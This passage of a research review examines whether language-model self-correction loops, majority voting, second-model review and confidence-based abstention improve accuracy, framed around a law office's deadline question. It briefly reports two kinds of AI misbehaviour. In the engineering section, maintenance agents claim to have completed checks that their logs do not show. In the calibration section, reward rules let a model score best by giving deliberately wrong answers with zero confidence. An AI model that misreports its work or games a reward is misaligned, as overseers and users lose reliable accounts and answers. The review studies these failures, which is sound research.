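Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, compared ordinary step-by-step answers with a review loop. The model first reasoned through a multiple-choice question. They then prompted it to act as a critical reviewer and check its answer for factual errors and logical flaws. If the model accepted its answer, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the model wrote new reasoning and a new answer, for up to ten rounds. It had no search tool or other source of outside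 information.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

GPT-4o gained about 13 right answers on MedQA but lost two on HeadQA and nine on PubMedQA, for a net gain of about two over all 2,017 questions. GPT-4o-mini's net gain was about five. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

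One reason for the small effect is that GPT-4o accepted its first answer in more than 85% of cases on each test. On PubMedQA it had 146 wrong answers but reopened fewer than 75 questions, so it must have approved at least 72 of the wrong answers, nearly half, without revision. Accuracy also levelled off after a few rounds, and GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA rose and fell from one round to the next.

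This is a direct test of intrinsic self-correction on specialist material, but it used exam questions and two models that are now old, so it can't show how a current agent with access to a patient's record would behave.

### Robots in homes that lack what they need

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied models that plan tasks for simulated household robots. Each model received an instruction and a list of the objects in the room, and had to write the robot's goals. The researchers then introduced mismatches between the instruction and the room. In one version, they added a distracting mention of an object that wasn't in the room to the instruction. In another, they removed everything the task required, so the right response was to write no plan.

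Three small models then revised their plans after receiving either general guidance or feedback that named the objects they had hallucinated. The table shows how often the plans mentioned the absent objects in VirtualHome, the more demanding of the two simulators.

| Model and mismatch | No feedback | General guidance | Hallucinated objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, distraction | 60.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
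| Gemma-2-9B, distraction | 81.0% | 65.5% | 5.3% |
| Qwen-14B, distraction | 72.7% | 47.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, impossible task | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, impossible task | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-14B, impossible task | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

Feedback that named the absent objects almost eliminated the distractions, because the model could delete one item and keep the rest of its plan. When the task was impossible, deleting the absent objects would have left nothing to do, and the models often kept planning with them. This more effective feedback also came from outside the model, since something had to compare the plan with the list of objects in the room.

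The feedback trial did not include larger models. Without feedback, GPT-4o mentioned 61% of the absent objects in impossible tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned 20%, so the problem also affects larger models. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that a plan could be free of hallucinations and still be wrong. A model told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one had the robot turn on the shower instead. This plan would score perfectly on the measure in the table because the shower exists.

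The law office could face a similar problem. The lawyers might ask for the strongest argument that the homeowner filed in time when no sound argument exists. If a reviewer then strikes out an invented judgment, the assistant may only replace it with a real but irrelevant one.

### Finance, engineering and law

*Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) reports the most favourable result in finance. Its system has three parts, which retrieve passages from company filings, write an answer and judge it. If the judge's score is too low, the system tries again with more passages and a more cautious prompt. Accuracy on 150 FinanceBench questions rose from 53% to 86%, but this result depended on the judge being able to see the correct answers in that test.

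Without access to the correct answers, the judge sent back 33 of the 150 responses, and Xiong and colleagues report that a retry corrected 12 of them. About 70 of the first attempts were wrong, so the judge missed more than half of the errors even if all 33 rejections were justified. Their formula counts an answer as corrected when the judge's score passes a threshold, so the 12 corrections may reflect the judge's scores rather than the answer key. They also report that the judge accepted 31% of answers in this mode, which is hard to reconcile with the 33 rejections, since those would seem to leave 117 accepted answers, or 78%.

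The number of passages also rose with each retry, from 10 to 20 and then 30. When the researchers kept this number fixed, the acceptance rate fell only from 31% to 30%. It fell to 28% when they kept the prompt the same, and to 23% when they allowed one retry instead of two. This suggests that the extra passages contributed little, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and acceptance by the judge does not measure accuracy.

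In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) tested self-review without an answer key on six kinds of task, including financial calculations from FinQA, software repair and household planning. Two open models with about 70 billion parameters solved each problem in steps, and in one version they stopped every three steps to complete a five-point checklist on their own reasoning. The checklist did not raise either model's score on any task, though each model attempted only ten problems per task. In a larger comparison with 300 problems, the models averaged 15.0% when they answered directly and 13.4% with Self-Refine. Reflexion, which uses feedback from the environment, reached 19.2%.

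In engineering, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) examined agents that handle industrial maintenance, for example by reading sensors and preparing work orders, in *Beyond Final Answers*. Human reviewers found a hallucination in 68.3% of 224 runs, and almost half of the affected runs contained more than one type. Procedural hallucinations were common, such as claiming to have completed a check that appears nowhere in the log. Badave and colleagues did not compare the agents with and without a revision step, so their results don't show whether revision would correct these errors.

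None of these trials covers legal research or summarising patient records. The legal and hospital studies described earlier measured finished answers and did not compare them before and after revision. Microsoft's diagnostic system also worked in steps, but it was compared with physicians rather than with the same system without revision. The effect of a review on a question like the homeowner's therefore has to be inferred from other fields.

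### Separating revision from training, retrieval and extra computation

Fine-tuning can train a model to reflect when it answers. In *MedReflect*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write training examples, each containing a medical answer with a mistake, followed by a question about the mistake, a reply to that question and the corrected text. They kept only reflections that led back to the known correct answer in at least 80% of repeated trials. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 of these examples and on versions of them with parts removed.

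| Training examples | MedQA | PubMedQA | Health questions from MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.0% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Mistake and correction only | 57.3% | 63.3% | 54.3% |
| With the reflective answer | 61.8% | 67.3% | 63.2% |
| With the reflective question | 63.7% | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| With both | 75.5% | 75.3% | 62.8% |

Fine-tuning on the mistakes and corrections alone barely changed the MedQA score, but adding the full reflection raised it by another 18.2 points. In another experiment, accuracy on most tests rose as the researchers replaced ordinary correct examples with reflective ones.

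That does not establish that the trained model corrects its own errors. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, wrote the reflective answers, and the trained model may have learned medical knowledge from them as well as a habit of checking. Reflection also makes the output longer, which gives the model more computation per question, and Huang and colleagues did not compare outputs of equal length. They scored only final answers, so their results do not show how often the model corrected a wrong first hypothesis.

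*Agent-Reflex* (2026) trains agents to notice failures and repair them locally. The complete method scored 45.9 and 12.3 on two sets of agent tasks. Removing any one component lowered the first score to between 41.3 and 44.5 and the second to between 8.9 and 10.9. Every component therefore seems to help, but these comparisons do not include the untrained agent.

*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes an assistant built for photonics, the engineering of devices that use light. The assistant rates its confidence before answering. If confidence is low, it splits the question into parts and searches for more information, up to five times. It may cite only documents retrieved in the session.

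| Measure, 60 questions | Assistant | Plain call to a GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the reference | 85% | 77% |
| Answers that contradict the reference | 3% | 20% |
| Average time | 54.6 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Average cost | 1.7 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Average input | 9,304 tokens | 313 tokens |

Bhavsar and colleagues credit the confidence check for much of the improvement. But the assistant also received about 30 times as much text as the system it was compared with, and no version used retrieval without self-evaluation, so the check's own effect is unclear. When experts rated answers to six of the questions, both systems scored 4.3 for correctness, but the assistant scored 4.2 for evidence and the other system 1.3.

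The confidence check also looks less selective than the overall result suggests. At the chosen threshold, the assistant answered 43 questions and withheld its answers to 17. Its accuracy was 88.4% on the 43 and 85% on all 60, which implies that 13 of the 17 withheld answers were right.

The effect was much larger in formal mathematics, where a compiler supplies the kind of conclusive check described earlier. In *Aria* (2025), an agent translates theorems into a formal language and has up to 16 attempts to revise each piece using the compiler's messages. With only one attempt, its accuracy fell from 44% to 14% on one set of problems and from 42.9% to zero on a set of conjectures. This comparison removes both the feedback and the extra attempts, so 16 attempts without the compiler's messages might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

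*Reflective Confidence* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of revision. When a model's confidence drops partway through a solution, the software can discard the attempt, restart from the last sentence or prompt the model to reflect on what went wrong. Accuracy was 73.3% with discarding, 76.7% with restarting and 83.3% with reflection. Reflection used only 9% more tokens than restarting, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, these scores match 22, 23 and 25 correct answers out of 30, so reflection may have beaten restarting by only two problems.

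### How the loops failed

In the tests with the five-point checklist, Huang read 100 of the models' self-reviews and found that 90 reported no problems, usually in stock phrases. The reviews changed one answer in 60 runs for Qwen2.5-72B and none in 60 for Llama-3.3-70B. About 7% of Qwen's runs and 23% of Llama's got stuck repeating themselves.

*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) shows how a self-correction loop can focus on format and miss a substantive error. Qwen3-8B answered questions that required combining facts from several passages. After a failure, one version wrote a free-form reflection. The other had to choose one of five error types, such as "wrong passage" or "faulty inference", and state a rule for correcting it. Software blocked every token that would break the required format.

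On 100 difficult questions, accuracy was 50% with free reflection and 38% with the fixed categories. With the fixed categories, the model blamed the format of its answer in 96 of the 100 first reviews. In 58 cases it repeated the same formatting error in every remaining attempt, although the reviews themselves were perfectly formatted. In the law office, this would be like a reviewer completing every field of a review form to report that the deadline should be written "14 May 2027" instead of "14.05.2027".

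The comparison favoured free reflection, because Zhou had chosen 55 of the questions from those this method had already solved. The difference in accuracy also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Neither problem explains why the model made the same diagnosis 96 times. A larger model might handle the required categories better.

Stopping too early is common when the model itself decides whether an answer is good enough. In *ReFlect*, models that judged answers accepted at least 76% of the wrong ones. Some systems also accept weaker answers on later attempts. In the finance system, the judge's threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.3, so an answer that scores 0.45 would fail on the first attempt but pass on the second.

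A loop can also continue for too long. The finance system's number check sometimes rejected a correct "$394.3 billion" because the filing said "$394,300 million", and the retry could then introduce a new error. With the checklist, the reviews used so much of the output limit that a quarter of Llama's runs did not finish.

### Typed error reports and rollback

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, designed a loop with explicit rules for these problems. A detector gives each answer an error score

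s = 0.4d + 0.35u + 0.25g

- **d** is the share of five sampled answers that differ from the most common one.
- **u** is the model's doubt about its least certain step, so a stated confidence of 35 out of 100 gives 0.65.
- **g** is 1 if any step fails to follow from the one before, and otherwise 0.

If s is above 0.3, the detector reports where the error is and its type: arithmetic, a gap in the logic or a false premise. The model then receives an instruction suited to that type of error, such as recomputing a particular step. The loop stops when s changes by less than 0.05 between rounds, or after three rounds at most. If the answer returns to what it was two rounds earlier, the software picks the version with the lowest score. If s rises by more than 0.1, the software restores the previous version (rollback).

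The researchers tested this on 440 general reasoning tasks, most of which contained a planted error. "Overshoot" in the table is the share of tasks in which s rose by more than 0.1 after a revision.

| Version | Accuracy | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | – |
| Complete system | 79.8% | 8.2% |
| Without the error detector | 72.4% | 19.3% |
| With generic instructions instead of typed ones | 74.2% | 14.8% |
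| Without the stopping rules | 76.7% | 17.5% |
| Without rollback | 77.1% | 15.6% |

The complete system beat chain-of-verification by 6.2 points on the specialised tasks and by 3.2 points on each of two public sets of questions. Typed reports contributed more to accuracy than the stopping rules or rollback did. But the planted errors belonged to the same three types that the detector checks for, which makes the test easier than ordinary use. Overshoot measures only a rise in the detector's own score, so it is not the same as the corruption rate.

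The score is least useful for a consistent, confident error. If the homeowner's assistant answers "three years" in all five samples, rates its least certain step at 95 and reasons correctly from that period, then s = 0.35 × 0.05, or about 0.02, and the detector would report no error. Even in the planted cases, false premises were the hardest type to repair. Repairs succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 78.3% for arithmetic errors.

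Typed reports have also helped in a narrower task. In *FineRef* (2026), a model learns to classify and correct errors in its citations. Removing the reflection step lowered its citation score by 5.8 points and its recall of correct answers by 5.2. The *FineRef* model had trained on the error types, whereas Zhou imposed them on a model without such training, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

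The *ReFlect* harness puts its checks in ordinary code. It sorts each problem by type, sends it to a suitable tool and rejects output in the wrong format. Compared with direct answers, the harness raised task success by 7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B and by 29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 56%. Much of the gain may come from the tools and from repeated sampling, which the harness uses for some types of problem. In the homeowner's case, a format check would catch a missing deadline but not a wrong one.

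Rollback requires a way to tell which version is better. The finance system keeps the highest-scoring answer from any round, which Xiong and colleagues describe as a guarantee that retries never make the output worse. But the guarantee covers only the judge's score. If a fluent but wrong answer in round two scores higher than a correct one from round one, the system will discard the correct answer.

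An agent may also act before it detects an error. Rollback can easily restore an earlier draft, but it can't withdraw a message the assistant has already sent telling the homeowner that she filed in time. The harness would have to hold back such actions until the checks are complete or a lawyer approves them.

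## How does revision compare with voting, a separate reviewer or declining to answer?

With the same amount of computation, majority voting has mostly matched or beaten self-revision on mathematics problems, although some newer revision methods do better. Voting fails when a model's most frequent answer is wrong, and a second model often makes the same mistake as the first. Declining to answer lowers the share of wrong answers, but it also withholds some right ones and leaves a person to handle the unanswered questions.

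### Why extra calls make an unequal comparison

Every round of criticism and rewriting uses extra model calls that could instead have produced more independent answers. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set.

| Responses per problem | Debate | Majority voting |
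|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scored more than six points higher than a single answer, which scored 76.7%, and slightly higher than a vote among three answers, the comparison its inventors had made. But debate used up to nine responses per problem, and a vote among nine scored 5.2 points higher than debate. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate helps by bringing copies of the model to a common answer, much as voting does, rather than by correcting errors.

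Comparing methods by number of responses is still imprecise because some responses are longer than others. One chain of thought might take 300 tokens, while three rounds of self-criticism might take 1,600. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) therefore counted every token the model generated, including its criticisms and reflections. Mirzaei drew 16 independent solutions to each problem, calculated how accurate voting would be with different numbers of solutions, and compared each method with voting that used the same number of tokens. The experiment covered seven methods, three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 150 problems from each of two mathematics sets.

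No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Voting scored higher in all 18 comparisons with methods in which the model inspects its own output. These included all ten results that were reliably worse than voting, though only two of the ten remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

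In one test that used exactly equal computation for both methods, Mirzaei had each model write eight solutions, then either asked it to pick the best or took the most common answer. Voting scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two sets for the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher for the largest, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models may therefore judge their own solutions about as well as voting does, but the experiment provides little evidence about today's strongest models.

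### Results that favour refinement

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) combined revision with voting in *Refining Over Resampling*. Their system writes eight solutions, refines each four times, then takes a vote. They tested four open models on five sets of competition mathematics, and the system beat an ordinary vote among eight solutions in 18 of the 20 combinations. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 29.4% to 58.0%, while the other three models gained between 2.6 and 6.6 points.

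Each refinement takes three calls (continue, criticise, correct), so the system makes 104 calls per problem, compared with eight for the vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions but not the total computation. Most of the largest gain came from repeated rewriting rather than criticism, since Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6% when they removed the criticism step.

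*CoRefine* (2026) provides better evidence for refinement because it compared methods with closer token budgets. Its system uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. It was tested on two sets of competition problems, HMMT25 and AIME24. With DeepSeek-8B on HMMT25, it scored 11.7 points higher than a 20-sample vote that used nearly the same number of tokens. On AIME24, it scored 90.0%, compared with 90.6% for voting, but used about a fifth of the tokens.

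Gains from revision also depend on the model's ability. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), the weakest model gained almost nothing from refining its answers, and the strongest had few errors left to fix. Models in between improved, but only slightly relative to the tokens they used. The study also found that debate outperformed a single agent reasoning at length with the same token budget, which contradicts an earlier result by Tran and Kiela.

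Revision compares better when it has outside feedback. In Arimbur's programming experiment, all but the smallest model did at least as well by repairing programs as by writing five independent ones. Repair also used fewer tokens. Llama 3.3 70B used 112,000 instead of 231,000, partly because repair stopped once a program passed its tests, while the other method always wrote five.

### When a vote strengthens an error

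Suppose the law office's assistant answers "in time" in 70% of runs and the correct "late" in 30%. The majority of nine independent runs would then be right only about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run. If each run were right 60% of the time, the same vote would be right about 73% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy on questions where the assistant's most common answer is right, and lowers it on questions where that answer is wrong.

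On hard questions, voting can hurt more often than not. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt on 56.6% of 198 graduate-level science questions for a small Qwen model, and on 65.7% for a Llama model that was close to guessing. Stronger models can have the same problem. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote among three Gemini runs scored 77.4%, while one ordinary run scored 78.5%. When Gemini got a question wrong, at least two of the runs often misread the video in the same way.

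Longer reasoning can make wrong answers more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This did limited damage to accuracy, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which counting the votes differently could have changed the result. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test reliably beat counting all answers equally.

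Software could instead use voting only on questions where it is likely to help. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that, for small models, a perfect rule for choosing those questions would always beat voting on every question while using 23% to 30% of the computation. A perfect rule needs the answer key, so their practical version relies on signals from the first answer. It saved 36% to 79% of the computation.

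### Review in a fresh session

Models correct an error more readily when it appears to come from someone else (the blind spot), so a developer might start a new session and show the model only the finished text. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them under four conditions, up to three times each. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

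| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, finished text only | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single ordinary review could be due to chance. The first version of the paper claimed that this lead was significant too. Song narrowed the claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Even in a fresh session, the reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors. It reported an average of 4.5 problems per text, about three of which matched no planted error.

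### Review by a different model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 texts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, bringing the total to 900 sessions with the earlier reviews. One fresh review by Claude plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

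A separate reviewer may help most by leaving correct answers alone. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer could send any of 100 answers back for revision.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers sent back | Right answers sent back | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | +6 points |
| A model from another family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | +12 points |

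The same model caught more errors than the other model, but it also sent back a third of the right answers. The other model's reviews did not turn any right answers into wrong ones. With only 100 problems, the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

If the second model is stronger, the office could use it for the first draft instead. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compared three open reasoning models on competition mathematics. Letting a second model overrule a weaker model's majority answer could raise accuracy, but the study did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

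### Why two models make the same mistake

A reviewer model from another company may share the first model's errors, because both can be trained on much of the same public text. If most legal pages still say "three years", both models may learn that rule, and one will then approve the other's error. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question on one leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made even more similar errors.

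*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a higher figure in a legal test. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Including weaker models in the vote may explain part of the gap. For the homeowner's deadline, a second model with the current statute in its prompt would be a more independent check than several models answering from memory.

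### Setting a confidence threshold

A developer can make a system abstain by having the model state its confidence in each answer and withholding answers below a threshold. The law office could choose the threshold by trying several on closed cases. A higher threshold should make the remaining answers more accurate but leave more questions unanswered.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *I-CALM*, testing GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. They made the model guess after each abstention, which showed how many right answers it had withheld.

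| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Confidence threshold | 56% | 32% | 82% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 81% |

Under the I-CALM prompt, a model has to give a confidence score and is told that it will get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The prompt also includes principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. The plain threshold worked slightly better on GPT-5 mini, but I-CALM did better on the two other models in the main comparison. The announced reward for abstaining changed behaviour far more than the penalty for errors did. Simply permitting "I don't know" had unpredictable effects, and one small Llama model then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

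The two methods that each answered 56% of the questions withheld almost a fifth of the right answers, and about a third of the answers they gave were still wrong. A threshold can only filter the answers a model produces, so it helps little when the model lacks the facts.

### Training a model to abstain

A threshold works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen3 model for this with the reward

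reward = y − (s − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the model's stated confidence. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the small model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved more of the problems, 68% compared with 40%. On factual questions, which the small model was not trained on, GPT-5 was better on both measures.

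Wu and colleagues also tried putting a confidence target in the prompt and penalising errors according to it, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training algorithm. It samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two answers are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the adjustment leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1, despite the larger penalty.

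He and colleagues removed the division and, as training went on, scaled down the rewards for high targets so that large penalties did not dominate. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. That accuracy was still below the 90% the user had asked for. If those averages applied to a single set of 100 questions, the model would go from 55 right and 26 wrong answers to 41 right and 10 wrong, losing 14 right answers and avoiding 16 wrong ones.

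### When the reward favours a wrong answer

Some reward rules favour wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, first rewarded calibration alone, with −(s − y)², where s is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model can always get the highest possible reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. A small Qwen2.5 model trained this way got almost nothing right on any of four data sets.

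Adding a point for a right answer fixes this only if the calibration penalty is not too large. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right and reports 40% confidence. Under the rule y − 2(s − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, its expected reward is 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.08. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher, at 0, and this is true whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. The rule that Wu and colleagues used has no factor of 2, so the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², where p is the chance of being right. This is 0.16 in the example, and it is above 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right.

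The doubled penalty had the predicted effect on some data. Tan and colleagues tested it on questions with some of the source documents removed. Accuracy was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone. On one mathematics set accuracy fell to almost zero, but on another it barely changed. Some of the answers counted as wrong were replies such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. Such a reply may suit a lawyer better than a guess, but the model also declined to answer questions it could have answered.

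### Passing cases to a person

If the law office's assistant performed like GPT-5 mini with the I-CALM prompt, it would answer 564 of 1,000 questions and refer 436 to the lawyers. At 15 minutes each, the referrals would take 109 hours. About 200 of the 564 direct answers would be wrong, and the lawyers would not see them. Referral therefore catches errors when a model is unsure, but someone also has to review its direct answers to catch confident errors.

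Experts who review a model's answers do not reliably catch its errors, especially when a cited source seems to support them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a model's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when no cited source seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time when one did. Supporting citations also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%. A model's good record can make this problem worse, as *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns.

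*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials that compared physicians with and without AI. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician, but again the two together were not clearly better than the AI alone. In another experiment, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

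In the homeowner's case, the assistant could attach the old handbook page to its answer of "three years". The page is real and gives that figure, so a lawyer who checks only whether the source supports the answer would approve it. To find the error, the lawyer would have to look up the statute now in force, which is most of the work the assistant was supposed to save.
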